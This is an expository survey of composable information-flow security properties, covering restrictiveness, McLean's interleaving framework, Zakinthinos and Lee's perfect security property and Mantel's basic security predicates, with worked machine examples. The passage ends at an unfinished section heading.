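The National Computer Security Center's *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988) includes a description of Ulysses, a design tool built around the hook-up theorem. McCullough and his colleagues at Odyssey Research Associates were developing it for the US Air Force. A designer draws the whole system as a diagram, then opens each icon and divides it into smaller parts. For each part that needs no further division, the designer writes a state machine, and Ulysses generates the statement to be proved, that the machine is "flow secure", the tool's name for its composable property. The theorem prover can handle simple cases automatically but needs human help with others.

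The developers' example is a distributed operating system, in which several computers share the work of answering users' requests. The designer starts with the computers and their users, then divides each computer into user interfaces, a network handler and a kernel, and then the kernel into parts such as a message switch and a program that locates the right computer for a request. Once each of the smallest parts has a proof, Ulysses infers that the whole system is flow secure. Designers can also find a flaw while the rest of the design is still a sketch. The example simplifies a real design, and the developers admitted that practical experience with the tool was limited.

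By the time Ulysses became Romulus, proving the individual components restrictive was clearly the difficult part. Proofs using McCullough's 1987 trace-based definition required complicated inductions over all the ways a trace could continue. Jim Alves-Foss and Karl Levitt responded with *incremental restrictiveness*, which considers one additional event at a time, and McCullough responded with the state-based definition. Both are stronger than the original definition, but they make proofs easier.

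Romulus narrows the task further by concentrating on buffered server processes. Such a process has a queue in front of it, takes one input at a time, produces some outputs and waits for the next input. The queue provides input totality, since it can accept an input even while the process is busy. (This assumes that the queue never fills up.) Building on work by their co-author David Rosenthal, Brackin and colleagues give conditions that the designer can check for each input:

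- Every output that responds to the input has at least the input's security level.
- If an observer isn't cleared to see the input, the process appears to that observer not to have changed state.
- If the observer is cleared to see it, any two states that looked the same beforehand allow the same outputs, and the states that follow also look the same.

The team built these conditions into HOL, a theorem prover, and used them to prove a simple message sorter secure, but had not yet produced a machine-checked proof that the conditions guarantee restrictiveness.

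Another way to make proofs easier is to fix the equivalence relation in advance. William Bevier and William Young's *behavioral nondeterministic security* treats two states as equivalent whenever the low user's current observation is the same. Van der Meyden and Zhang report that work on verifying operating systems has used closely related definitions. Fixing the relation removes the need to search for one but rejects more machines. One of their example machines ignores high commands and answers low commands with 0, 0 and then 1 forever. It fails the definition because a low user who has just seen 0 might see either 0 or 1 next.

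Many programs do not fit the one-input-at-a-time pattern. A program that asks a file server for a file usually stops and waits for the reply, and if the request is high, the wait can delay low work. Romulus therefore includes a variant with separate conditions for the server and the client. If each meets its conditions, the combined system is restrictive. If several servers call one another, the designer should also be able to rank them so that each calls only servers of lower rank. Otherwise they could wait for each other forever.

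The most demanding condition requires the server to be able to complete a high request without first doing any lower-level work. Suppose a client receives a high input that needs the server, followed by a low input that doesn't. If the server has to finish some low outputs before it replies, the client's low output must come after them. The high input then rules out one possible order of low outputs, which an observer might notice. Brackin and colleagues consider this channel small, hard to control, and much less important than timing channels. They suggest that designers could leave the condition out of the proof and analyze the channel separately.

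Another variant, shared-state restrictiveness, is for machines that communicate by changing shared variables instead of sending messages. If a machine can make a change on its own from one state, it must be able to match that change from every equivalent state, using only its own changes. This property is composable if the machines agree on what counts as low information in each shared variable and each accepts the other's changes. It does not require input totality, so the machines can restrict which changes their surroundings may make. But the condition applies only to changes the machine itself makes, so a proof for one machine assumes that everything around it also behaves securely.

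## Which connections are safe: side by side, one-way and in a loop

Every connection preserves restrictiveness and forward correctability, but some machines that satisfy GNI, such as B, have neither property. A designer who has to use such machines needs to know which connections are safe for them.

### Why the standard theory does not apply

Computer scientists already had a theory of composition for ordinary requirements. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider define a property as a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. They showed that every property combines a safety property, which rules out something bad, such as the mail counter issuing a receipt without a packet, with a liveness property, which guarantees that something good eventually happens, such as every packet getting a receipt.

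Abadi and Lamport built their composition principle on this framework. An engineer proves each component correct on the assumption that its neighbours behave properly, and the principle gives conditions under which the proofs justify each other's assumptions. Connecting a component to others can remove some of its traces but can't add any. Removing traces never violates an ordinary requirement, but it can violate GNI, which requires certain alternative traces to exist.

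McLean (1994) proves in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that no set of traces can define secrecy. Take the requirement that any low behaviour must be possible together with any high behaviour. Suppose a system met this requirement exactly when all its traces belonged to some set Π. A system that can produce every trace meets the requirement, so Π must contain every trace. But then every system would meet it, including one that repeats each high input as its next low output.

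The argument also applies to some requirements unrelated to secrecy. McLean imagines a system that receives a set of integers and returns them in some order. For integrity, we might require that low users cannot influence the order that high users see, and for availability, that they cannot cause delays for high users. In each case the system must be able to behave the same way whatever the low users do, which we cannot determine from a single trace.

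The framework covers only properties of single traces, but some other properties have good substitutes within it. For example, Abadi and Lamport approximate the average response time over all possible runs by the average over one long trace. McLean sees no equally simple substitute for secrecy.

### Building a third trace from two

McLean's alternative relies on a pattern that several possibilistic properties share. Each requires that, for any two traces of a system, some combination of the two is also a trace.

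In his model, a system runs in steps, and in each step every channel carries a value or stays blank. With one high user and one low user, there are four channels, an input and an output for each. A selective interleaving function takes two traces and builds a third. Its type assigns a number to each channel:

- 1 if the function copies the channel from the first trace
- 2 if it copies the channel from the second trace
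- 0 if the function may put anything there

A system is closed under a function *f* if *f*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is a trace of the system whenever *t*₁ and *t*₂ are. McLean obtains four properties this way. In two of them, the first argument is always a blank trace, in which nothing ever happens.

| Property | First trace | High input | High output | Low input and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | any | 1 | 1 | 2 |
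| GNI | any | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Noninference | blank | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Generalized noninference | blank | 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Separability* requires that everything the high user sees and does in one trace be compatible with everything the low user sees and does in another, as if the two were using separate machines. The mail counter isn't separable, because a packet still waiting for its receipt is incompatible with a flash of the lamp.

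GNI differs from separability only in letting the high outputs adapt, as the mail counter does when it issues the missing receipts.

*Noninference*, which Colin O'Halloran proposed in 1990, requires that deleting all high events from a trace leaves another possible trace of the system. The counter satisfies this too, but so does the leaky version, whose lamp may flash green only if no packet has arrived. Deleting packets never makes a flash impossible, but inserting one can, and noninference requires nothing about insertions.

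Noninference can also be too strict. Zakinthinos and Lee give the example of a system that only records all low events on a high device. Suppose a logging counter has no high inputs. It produces a high output called *log* for each letter, and its lamp flashes only when it has logged every letter received so far. Deleting *log* from ⟨letter, log, green⟩ leaves ⟨letter, green⟩, which is impossible, so the counter fails noninference. But it can't leak a high user's secrets, because no high user can give it any input.

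*Generalized noninference* avoids this by allowing high outputs to remain. It requires only that, for every trace, there is another trace with the same low events and no high inputs. The logging counter satisfies this property, but so does the leaky mail counter.

For systems with a blank trace, separability is the strongest of the four properties and generalized noninference the weakest. GNI and noninference lie in between. Neither implies the other, since the leaky counter satisfies noninference but not GNI, and the logging counter satisfies GNI but not noninference.

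### McLean's results for each connection

With this framework, a single theorem for each kind of connection covers all four properties, including pairs of components with different properties. The table gives McLean's results. "No guarantee" means that the outcome depends on the particular systems.

| Properties of the two components | Side by side | One-way | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both separability | separability | separability | separability |
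| Both noninference | noninference | noninference | noninference |
| One separability, one noninference | noninference | noninference | noninference |
| Both GNI | GNI | GNI | no guarantee |
| One separability, one GNI | GNI | GNI | no guarantee |
| Both generalized noninference | generalized noninference | claimed in 1994, but false | no guarantee |

The row that mixes separability with noninference assumes that each component can stay blank throughout. Without this assumption, separability does not imply noninference.

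In the side-by-side column, the components exchange nothing, so we can combine traces for each one separately and put the results together. McLean also proves the converse, that closure of the whole implies the corresponding closure of each part.

McLean illustrates the one-way connection with two systems that, in each step, copy their low input to their low output. The first system also adds its two inputs to get its high output, while the second multiplies its two inputs. If *h* is the high input and *l* the low input, the first system sends the high value *h* + *l* and the low value *l* to the second, which produces the high output (*h* + *l*) × *l* and the low output *l*.

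Suppose one trace has *h* = 7 and *l* = 4 in some step, and another *h* = 3 and *l* = 2. GNI requires a trace that combines the 7 with the 2. The first system then sends 9 and 2, and the second produces 18 and 2. The low user sees 2 going in and 2 coming out, as in the second trace, so the composite satisfies GNI. Neither component is separable, because low inputs affect high outputs. In the first system, a high input of 7 and a high output of 11 can occur together only if the low input is 4.

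The general argument for two GNI systems in a one-way connection takes four steps:

1. Choose the high inputs from one trace and the low events from another. The first system has a trace that combines them, possibly with new high outputs.
2. These outputs reach the second system as new high inputs. Its low inputs are unchanged.
3. By GNI, the second system has a trace with the new high inputs and its old low events, possibly with new high outputs of its own.
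4. These outputs leave the composite without affecting either component.

The argument also needs the second system to accept whatever the first can send it, which McLean's compatibility condition guarantees.

The same argument does not work for generalized noninference, which allows the first system to send new high outputs but does not require the second to tolerate them. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that McLean was therefore wrong to claim that one-way connections preserve generalized noninference. They say the version McLean published in 1996 corrects the mistake.

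Putting a relay in front of the leaky mail counter shows the failure. In each step, the relay sends the counter a packet unless someone has just given the relay a secret. Both components satisfy generalized noninference, because the relay has no low events and the counter can produce any sequence of flashes if no packets arrive. But if the composite's lamp flashes green in the first step, no packet has arrived, so someone must have given the relay a secret. The composite therefore fails generalized noninference, because no trace without secrets starts with a green flash.

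The order of the components matters here. If the first component satisfies noninference, it can drop its high outputs along with its high inputs, so the second receives no high inputs and needs only generalized noninference. If the second component satisfies GNI, it can accept any high inputs without changing its low events, so the first needs only generalized noninference. Neither condition is met when the relay feeds the leaky counter, because the relay satisfies GNI but not noninference, and the counter satisfies noninference but not GNI.

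A GNI relay in front of the counter causes a leak, even though GNI is stronger than generalized noninference. This also refutes a pattern McLean thought he saw in his results, that a one-way connection preserves a property if the other component has the same property or a stronger one.

### Why the argument fails with feedback

With feedback, the fourth step of the argument is no longer true, because the second system's new high outputs return to the first as inputs. The trace we chose for the first system may not contain those inputs.

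We could try to build the combined trace gradually, choosing a new pair of component traces whenever the old pair stops matching. McLean shows that this proves only the first of the following statements, while GNI requires the second:

- For every step *i*, there is a pair of component traces that match each other up to step *i*.
- There is a pair of component traces that match each other at every step.

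The first statement does not imply the second, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. In the parity example, adding another ping or pong can always postpone the mismatch but never remove it.

McLean discusses another of McCullough's examples, in which two machines answer each high input with one high output until a low signal cancels all further processing. A machine that has answered every input by then may publicly report *nothing to cancel*, but it doesn't have to.

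When a machine runs alone, a report of *nothing to cancel* doesn't rule out high inputs, since the machine may have answered them all. But if each machine sends its answers to the other, a single high input from outside starts an endless exchange, because every answer is a new high input for the other machine. From then on, one of the machines always has an unanswered input. If both report *nothing to cancel*, the observer knows that no high input came from outside.

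This example also leaks in the probabilistic sense. McLean assumes that a machine with nothing to cancel reports this half the time, that messages arrive instantly, and that either machine is equally likely to be the one that must answer.

| Public reports | Without a secret | With a secret |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine reports | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first reports | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second reports | 25% | 25% |
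| Both report | 25% | 0% |

Unlike the parity machines, these leak even to someone who watches only one of them, because a given machine's chance of reporting drops from 50% to 25% when there is a secret. McLean puts the capacity of the whole channel at about 0.17 bits per use, though the probabilities in the table give 0.16.

Feedback can create a channel between two components that each have zero capacity on their own. If a machine is slow, a Trojan horse can flood it with high inputs so that it is still working when the signal comes, which lowers the chance of a report even when the machine runs alone. A fast enough machine has always finished by then, so it reports half the time whatever the Trojan horse does, and its capacity is zero. In the composite, speed doesn't help because every answer creates a new message to answer, so the capacity is positive.

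A connection's safety depends largely on how many traces it leaves available. A possibilistic property requires that for any two traces of a system, there is a third that combines them. In a feedback connection, the components' traces must match in both directions. Few pairs do, so the third trace is often missing. McLean finds the same problem when designers combine specifications instead of machines. If a system may do only what two secure specifications both allow, each can exclude traces that the other's security depends on.

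Some loops are safe, however. McLean describes a machine that copies its low input to its low output and answers any high input with a random high output. Connecting two such machines with feedback preserves GNI, because changing one machine's high outputs never affects the other's low outputs or makes a high output impossible.

### What a designer can do about loops

McLean's one-way theorem covers two components at a time, but a real system may contain dozens. Zakinthinos and Lee (1996), in *How and why feedback composition fails*, prove that a system whose components all satisfy GNI can fail to satisfy it only if two of them are composed with feedback. They also give necessary and sufficient conditions for such a system to satisfy GNI, and derive a design procedure from their theorems. Restrictiveness and *n*-forward correctability, a relative of forward correctability, are composable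 because each rules out one of the conditions needed for a failure.

The practical benefit is that a designer who has proved GNI for every component can concentrate on the loops. For the two parity machines, the work might go like this:

1. *Check the components.* A and B both satisfy GNI.
2. *Look for loops.* Pings and *stop* go from A to B, and pongs go from B to A, so there is a loop. If the pongs went anywhere else, the designer could stop here.
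3. *Follow the repairs around the loop.* Hiding a secret sets off an endless exchange of pings and pongs, all of which have to come before *stop*, so the composite fails.
4. *Change the loop and check again.* The designer can cut the return line, or replace B with machine C, which can postpone its repairs until after *stop*.

A designer who has to keep both B and the return line can instead change how the machines are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that one method of composition preserves noninterference even with feedback. For A and B, a return line that can delay pongs for as long as necessary is enough.

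To check this, suppose that *s* secrets, *n* pings and *q* pongs occur before *stop*, and that A has not yet received *d* of the pongs when *stop* occurs. B counts *n* + *q* events and A counts *s* + *n* + *q* − *d*. The counts differ by *s* − *d* instead of *s*, so a suitable *d* can make the reports match or differ for any number of secrets. The numbers of pings and pongs can then be chosen to give any pair of reports, so the composite satisfies GNI.

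If late pongs are rare, this protection is only possibilistic. But if *d* is equally likely to be odd or even, regardless of everything else, comparing the reports reveals nothing about *s*.

### Properties as conditions on what one observation leaves open

Zakinthinos and Lee developed their own general theory in 1997, partly because McLean's framework gives no information about a composite when none of his theorems apply to its pair of components. It also doesn't explain what went wrong in those cases.

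A low observer who has seen a sequence of low events knows that the system has produced one of the traces containing exactly those low events in that order. For a trace τ of a system *S*, Zakinthinos and Lee call this set of traces the low-level equivalent set, LLES(τ, *S*). In the original mail counter, the set for a single green flash includes ⟨green⟩, ⟨packet, receipt, green⟩, ⟨green, packet⟩ and many others. In the leaky version, it contains only traces with no packet before the flash.

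A security property, on their definition, is a requirement that each of these sets contain enough traces. Formally, *P* is a security property if there is a predicate *Q* such that, for every system *S*,

*P*(*S*) holds if and only if *Q*(LLES(τ, *S*)) holds for every trace τ of *S*.

For generalized noninference, *Q* requires the set to contain a trace without high inputs. For GNI, *Q* requires the set to contain a trace for every interleaving of the observed low events with high inputs. We can compare two properties by checking whether one's predicate implies the other's.

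Zakinthinos and Lee use this framework to look for a property that stops all information flow from high to low without also banning harmless flow from low to high. Separability goes too far, because it rejects systems that keep a high log of low events. Their alternative is the *perfect security property* (PSP), which has two conditions:

- *Deletion*: removing all high events from a trace leaves a trace.
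- *Insertion*: let βα be a trace in which α contains no high events, and let *e* be a high event. If β*e* is a trace, then β*e*α is also a trace.

The insertion condition applies only where the high event could have occurred. Suppose we change the logging counter so that its lamp no longer waits for the log. The counter still can't log a letter before the letter arrives, so the sequence ⟨log, letter⟩ is impossible and the counter is not separable. But the counter satisfies PSP, which never requires a log before the letter arrives.

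The original mail counter satisfies GNI but not PSP. Both ⟨green⟩ and ⟨packet⟩ are traces, so PSP's insertion condition requires ⟨packet, green⟩, which is impossible. An observer who sees a flash learns that no packet is waiting for its receipt. This does not violate GNI because GNI protects only high inputs, and the receipt could have come in time. PSP also protects high outputs and the order of high events.

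### Why PSP is composable, and whether it is the weakest

Under PSP, if a high event can occur, the same low events must remain possible after it, without any additional high outputs to repair the sequence. This makes the proof of composability short, even for systems with feedback.

Deletion carries over because each component can produce its own low events without the high ones. For insertion, suppose that βα and β*e* are traces of the composite and that α contains no high events. If *e* belongs to a component, PSP lets that component produce its share of β*e*α. If not, the component's share of β*e*α is the same as its share of βα, which it can already produce. Every component's share is therefore a trace, and so is β*e*α.

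The drawback of this simplicity is that PSP rejects some machines that are safe to connect. A and C are both restrictive, so by the hook-up theorem their composite is too. But neither satisfies PSP, because each has to send an extra high output to hide a high input.

Zakinthinos and Lee also claim that PSP is the weakest property that prevents all flow from high to low. Their proof considers a system that violates the insertion condition. In this system, the low events in α are possible after β but not after β*e*. A low user who sees these events can therefore rule out that β*e* came first, and so learns something about high activity.

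This argument does not cover systems that violate only the deletion condition. One example is the original logging counter, whose lamp waits for the log. Removing the log from ⟨letter, log, green⟩ leaves an impossible sequence, so the counter fails PSP. The low user who sees the flash learns that the counter has logged the letter, but a low user sent the letter, and no high user can affect whether the counter logs it. Zakinthinos and Lee themselves argue that an observer gains nothing from knowing about high outputs that low users caused. By that standard, PSP rejects a system in which no information flows from high users, and some weaker property would be enough.

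### What interleaving functions cannot express

Zakinthinos and Lee offered PSP as a property that McLean's framework can't express. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* (Halpern and Petride, 2018) examines this limit more carefully. With four channels and three choices for each, there are only 3⁴ = 81 types of selective interleaving function, and some of these are equivalent or place no restriction on a system.

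No type expresses *double generalized noninterference*, although each of its two halves has its own type. One half is GNI, and the other is its mirror image, which requires that low inputs make no difference to what the high user sees.

To prove this, Halpern and Petride use systems in which every channel carries a single bit that never changes during a trace. One system allows 15 of the 16 possible combinations, excluding only the one with 1 on both high channels and 0 on both low channels. This system satisfies double GNI because one output can always take a value that avoids the missing combination. But any type that copies some channels from each trace and leaves none open can produce the missing combination from two allowed ones. Separability, for example, can take the high bits from a trace of all ones and the low bits from a trace of all zeros. The system therefore satisfies double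 GNI but is not closed under any such type, so no such type can represent double GNI.

Closure under a type that leaves a channel open does not guarantee GNI. Consider a system whose high input always equals its low input, and whose outputs can take any value. It violates GNI, because a low user who knows the low input also knows the high one. But it is closed under every type that leaves one of the inputs open, since the open input can be set equal to the other. Halpern and Petride use similar systems to rule out the types that leave an output open.

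The types are therefore not closed under conjunction, so two properties may each have a type even though their combination has none. McLean's theorems still apply to each property separately, so this limits what the framework can express but does not undermine the results in the table. The framework also does not cover forward correctability, as Mantel points out. This gap is more serious for a theory of composition, because the framework cannot explain why one of the best-known composable properties is composable.

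Halpern and Petride also show that *nondeducibility on strategies*, which protects both the high user's inputs and how the user chooses them, has no type.

These limits disappear if we allow arbitrary sets of functions instead of the 81 types. Every security property can then be represented, provided there are only countably many possible traces. However, the general construction starts from a list of the systems that satisfy the property, and having that list makes the functions unnecessary. A more useful extension lets a function return a set of traces, all of which must belong to the system. Properties expressed this way are closed under conjunction, and double GNI has a natural definition.

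PSP needs only a single ordinary function, which takes two traces. If the first has the form βα and the second β*e*, where *e* is a high event and α contains no high events, the function returns β*e*α. Otherwise it returns the low events of the first trace. So Zakinthinos and Lee's claim is wrong for interleaving functions in general, though Halpern and Petride believe it holds for McLean's types.

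They also criticize Zakinthinos and Lee's definition of a security property, for which they see no independent motivation. Properties that fit the definition are closed under conjunction but not under disjunction. For example, suppose a system may show the low user only zeros or only ones, but must not be capable of both. A predicate that examines one low observation at a time has to accept the observation of zeros and the observation of ones, so it also accepts a system that can produce either.

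This objection matters less in practice than the one about conjunction, because evaluators often need a system to meet several requirements at once but rarely need it to meet either one of two. Halpern and Petride also question more broadly whether closure conditions are the right basis for defining security, although they see promise in Mantel's approach of assembling such conditions from smaller ones.

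## Mantel's building blocks for information-flow properties

By 2000, researchers had proposed many possibilistic properties, often with such subtle differences that it was hard to see how they were related. Mantel's *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* (2000) breaks these properties into small conditions called basic security predicates (BSPs). The same few BSPs appear in many properties, and designers can also combine them into new properties. In 2002, Mantel used BSPs to explain why some properties are preserved when components are connected in a given way and others aren't.

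The framework is MAKS, short for "modular assembly kit for security properties". It describes systems and connections as Zakinthinos and Lee do, with events, inputs, outputs, traces and projections, but it allows a system to refuse inputs.

### Views

A definition in MAKS combines a flow policy, which specifies who may learn about which events, with a security predicate, which specifies exactly what the system must do to comply.

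The policy groups events into domains, such as low events and high inputs. For each pair of domains, it states whether the second sees the first's events, must learn nothing about them, or does not see them but may infer them. This gives each domain a view, which sorts all the system's events into three sets:

- *Vis*, the visible events, which the observer sees directly
- *Con*, the confidential events, about which the observer must learn nothing
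- *Neu*, the neutral events, which the observer doesn't see but the policy doesn't protect

The system is secure if the predicate holds for every view. With two levels, only the low observer's view matters, since nothing is kept confidential from the high user.

Two policies are enough for the properties discussed so far. In the first, only high inputs are confidential. For the mail counter, this makes packets confidential, receipts neutral, and letters and flashes visible. In the second, all high events are confidential, so receipts are confidential too and no events are neutral. A correction may change only neutral events, so the counter can hide a packet by adding a receipt under the first policy but not under the second.

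### Six basic security predicates

Every BSP requires that, when the confidential events in a trace are perturbed, some correction of the neutral events produces a valid trace of the system. The visible events stay the same throughout.

| BSP | Perturbation | Permitted correction |
|---|---|---|
| R (removal) | delete all confidential events | change neutral events anywhere |
| BSD (backwards strict deletion) | delete the last confidential event | change neutral events after that point |
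| BSI (backwards strict insertion) | insert a confidential event with no others after it | change neutral events after that point |
| BSIA (the same for admissible events) | as for BSI, but only if the event is admissible there | as for BSI |
| FCD (forward correctable deletion) | delete the last confidential event if a visible event directly follows it | change neutral events after the visible event, and put only certain ones before it |
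| FCI (forward correctable insertion) | insert a confidential event directly before a visible one, with no others after it | as for FCD |

*Backwards strict* means that nothing before the perturbation may change. In symbols, let *c* be a confidential event and α a sequence without confidential events. The two main conditions are:

- BSD: if β *c* α is a trace, then β α′ is a trace for some α′.
- BSI: if β α is a trace, then β *c* α′ is a trace for some α′.

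In both cases α′ must have the same visible events as α and no confidential ones. BSD prevents the observer from deducing that a confidential event has occurred, and BSI prevents the observer from deducing that one hasn't. The leaky mail counter satisfies BSD but not BSI. Its lamp may flash green only if no packet has arrived, so a green flash reveals that none has.

We can remove all the confidential events from a trace by applying BSD to one event at a time, starting with the last, so BSD implies R. We can then use BSI to insert any other sequence of confidential events, one at a time from left to right.

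BSI requires the system to accept every confidential event at any time. This is reasonable for inputs but rarely for outputs. For example, the counter can't issue a receipt before it has received a packet. BSIA therefore requires an insertion only where the event is admissible. The designer chooses a set of events ρ, and an event *c* is admissible after β if there is a trace γ *c* where γ and β contain the same events from ρ in the same order. If ρ is smaller, γ and β have to agree on less, so more events are admissible and BSIA is stricter.

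FCD and FCI have three parameters. The set ∇ determines which visible events the condition applies to, and Υ does the same for confidential events. The third set, Δ, contains the neutral events that a correction may place before the visible event. FCI, for example, requires the following for every *v* in both *Vis* and ∇, and every *c* in both *Con* and Υ:

- If β *v* α is a trace, then β *c* δ *v* α′ is a trace for some α′ and some sequence δ of neutral events from Δ.

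As before, α contains no confidential events, and α′ must have the same visible events as α and no confidential ones.

### Assembling the known properties

With these parts, each known property becomes a policy and a short list of BSPs.

| Property | Confidential events | BSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | all high events | BSD, BSIA with ρ = high events |
| Nondeducibility on outputs | all high events | BSD, BSIA with ρ = high events and low user inputs |
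| Perfect security property (PSP) | all high events | BSD, BSIA with ρ = all events |
| Noninference | all high events | R |
| Forward correctability | high inputs | BSD, BSI, FCD, FCI |
| GNI | high inputs | BSD, BSI |
| Generalized noninference | high inputs | R |

For forward correctability, ∇ and Υ contain all inputs and Δ is empty, so no correction may come between the high input and the low input. The GNI in the table is McCullough's stricter version. *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties* (Bračevac, Gay and colleagues, 2018) also defines the weaker version, using two further BSPs, D and I. These differ from BSD and BSI only in letting neutral events before the perturbation change as well.

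Nondeducibility on outputs, which Joshua Guttman and Mark Nadel proposed in 1988, is new here. It belongs between separability and PSP, and the three differ only in ρ. The logging counter whose lamp doesn't wait for the log satisfies PSP but not separability, and ρ explains the difference:

- *Separability* ignores low events when it decides what is admissible, so a log entry counts as admissible even before any letter has arrived.
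- *Nondeducibility on outputs* also compares low user inputs. A log entry is not admissible until a letter has arrived, so the counter passes. It would fail if it logged its own flashes instead, because flashes are outputs and the comparison ignores them.
- *PSP* compares all events, so it requires an insertion only where the event could really have come next. Both versions of the counter pass.

The table also shows which properties imply others:

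- separability ⇒ nondeducibility on outputs ⇒ PSP ⇒ noninference ⇒ generalized noninference
- forward correctability ⇒ GNI ⇒ generalized noninference

The first two implications hold because ρ grows. PSP implies noninference, and GNI implies generalized noninference, because BSD implies R. Noninference implies generalized noninference because generalized noninference does not protect high outputs, which only makes corrections easier. Forward correctability is GNI with two added conditions.

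In MAKS, separability does not imply GNI, although it does in McLean's framework. Consider a machine that accepts one packet and then refuses all others, with a lamp that flashes independently. This system is separable but violates BSI, which would require it to accept a second packet. McLean's version of GNI takes its high inputs from another trace of the same system, so it never requires the system to accept inputs it would refuse. If a machine accepts every high input at any time, separability implies GNI in MAKS too.

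### Merging the traces of two components

Mantel derives all his composition results from one lemma, which generalizes the one Johnson and Thayer used for forward correctability. His lemma merges a trace of each component into a trace of the composite, like the two sides of a zipper.

The composite has a view, and so does each component. The views must fit together in three ways:

- An event that belongs to a component is visible there exactly when it is visible in the composite.
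- An event that is confidential in the composite is confidential in every component it belongs to.
- No event is neutral for both components.

The last requirement prevents the repairs from conflicting. If pings were neutral for both of two connected machines, one machine could repair its trace by adding a ping while the other repaired its own by removing one, and the two traces would then contain different numbers of pings. Under this requirement, a neutral event of one component that also belongs to the other can be neither neutral nor visible there, so it must be confidential. The other component's insertion conditions therefore apply to it. Pings, for example, are neutral for machine A, which sends them, and confidential for the machine that receives them.

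For the lemma, suppose the composite has produced β so far. Each component has a continuation, *t*₁ or *t*₂, that contains no events confidential for it. Let λ be a sequence of visible events that agrees with both continuations. The lemma states that the composite can continue from β with exactly the visible events in λ and no confidential ones, provided one of four conditions holds:

1. Neither component's neutral events reach the other.
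2. The first component's neutral events do not reach the second, and the first satisfies BSI.
3. The second component's neutral events do not reach the first, and the second satisfies BSI.
4. Both components satisfy BSI. In addition, for every visible event they share, at least one component satisfies FCI with respect to the other's neutral events, and its corrections before the visible event use only events that the other component does not take part in.

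Under the first condition, the continuations share only visible events, and these already agree with λ, so we can interleave the other events freely.

Under the third condition, the first component's continuation may contain neutral events that the second receives as unexpected confidential inputs. BSI lets us insert these inputs into the second component's continuation one at a time. The second component's trace may need corrections, but these don't affect the first component. The second condition works the same way with the components' roles swapped.

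Under the fourth condition, we merge the two components' traces one visible event at a time. Let *v* be the next visible event. If both components take part in it, suppose the second is the one that satisfies FCI for *v*.

1. Take the neutral events that the second component sends to the first before *v*, and insert them into the first continuation using BSI. The first component may respond with corrections of its own before *v*.
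2. Take all the neutral events that the first component now sends to the second before *v*, and insert them into the second continuation directly before *v*, using FCI. Any corrections the second component makes before *v* do not involve the first, so the exchange stops.
3. Both components can now produce *v*. Continue with the next visible event.

If only one component takes part in *v*, we use BSI to insert the neutral events that this component sends before *v* into the other component's continuation. The other component's corrections can come after *v*.

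Machines A and C meet the fourth condition. When A adds a ping before *stop* to hide a secret, C can accept the ping because C satisfies FCI for *stop*. C answers with a pong just before its own report. A takes no part in that report, and BSI lets A accept the pong.

If B replaces C, the second step fails. B can absorb a ping before *stop* only by sending a pong before *stop*, and A takes part in pongs. A can't take over B's role either, because A would have to send a ping.

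To prove that a composite satisfies BSI, we also need BSD for each component. The components' original traces may contain shared events, such as pings, that are neutral in the composite but confidential for the receiver. BSD lets us remove these events from the continuations, as the lemma requires, and merging then restores only those that the corrections need. Once one of the four conditions holds, BSD and R carry over to the composite without any additional property.

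### Three classes of composition result

The second and third conditions differ only in which component comes first, so Mantel groups the results into three classes.

In the first class, corrections in one component do not affect the other. Placing two systems side by side guarantees this because they share no events, so every property in the table is preserved. The choice of policy can also guarantee it. If all high events are confidential, there are no neutral events to send, so noninference, separability and PSP are preserved under any connection, including a loop.

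Composition preserves nondeducibility on outputs as long as low user inputs remain unconnected. Connecting one to another component makes it internal, so it no longer counts in determining what is admissible for the composite. The property may then require inserting confidential events that the components' proofs don't cover.

A one-way connection also keeps corrections apart if the first component satisfies noninference, which is why the second then needs only generalized noninference.

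The second class covers corrections that affect the other component in one direction. A one-way connection therefore preserves GNI, which includes BSI. The second component can also be a separable system that accepts all inputs, since such a system satisfies BSI.

In the third class, corrections affect both components. BSI alone is not enough, because when an event is inserted, each component's correction can require another correction in the other component before the same visible event. GNI contains no condition that stops this exchange, which can go on forever, as it does between the parity machines A and B. Forward correctability includes FCI for all inputs and allows no corrections before the low input. Any visible event that two components share is an input of one of them, so one component can always end the exchange.

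This classification groups cases differently from McLean's, which sorts them by type of connection. Noninference in a loop and generalized noninference side by side are in different columns of McLean's table, but both hold because a correction never reaches the other component. Mantel's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that meets none of them may still be secure.

### Weakened forward correctability

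The lemma uses FCI but not FCD, so a composable property doesn't need FCD. The fourth condition also allows some corrections before the shared visible event, as long as the other component takes no part in them. Internal events always meet this requirement.

Mantel therefore defines *weakened forward correctability* as the combination of BSD, BSI and FCI, treating only high inputs as confidential. The sets ∇ and Υ still contain all inputs, but Δ now contains all internal events. Connecting systems that have this property always produces a system that has it too, and every forward correctable system has it.

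Mantel's example of a system that satisfies only the weaker property has three kinds of events. We can picture it as a gate:

- *key*, a high input that the gate accepts at any time
- *unlock*, a high output that can occur only as the first event
- *visitor*, a low input that the gate accepts at most once, and only after a key or an unlock

Inserting a key never prevents the visitor from entering, so the gate satisfies BSI and FCI. It also satisfies BSD, because if we delete the key from ⟨key, visitor⟩, the gate can unlock itself instead, giving ⟨unlock, visitor⟩. But FCD does not allow us to add a high output before the visitor, and ⟨visitor⟩ alone is impossible, so the gate is not forward correctable.

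The example also works if the gate never refuses a low input. Suppose the gate always accepts visitors, but can flash a green lamp only if a key or an unlock came before the first visitor. After the key is deleted from ⟨key, visitor, green⟩, the trace still needs an unlock before the visitor, so FCD fails.

The example contradicts a 1996 claim by Zakinthinos and Lee that forward correctability is the weakest composable property that works only by ruling out a certain kind of condition on low inputs. Weakened forward correctability also restricts only what happens before low inputs, but it is weaker. Mantel notes that the theorem behind the claim relies on several notions that Zakinthinos and Lee never defined formally, such as making a condition "false".

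Mantel concludes that the new property makes forward correctability obsolete, just as forward correctability made restrictiveness obsolete. This is convincing for composition alone, since more components satisfy the weaker requirement and the finished system is still guaranteed to satisfy GNI. An engineer who has already proved the stronger property can still use that proof, because the stronger property implies the weaker one.

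### Properties that hold without a proof

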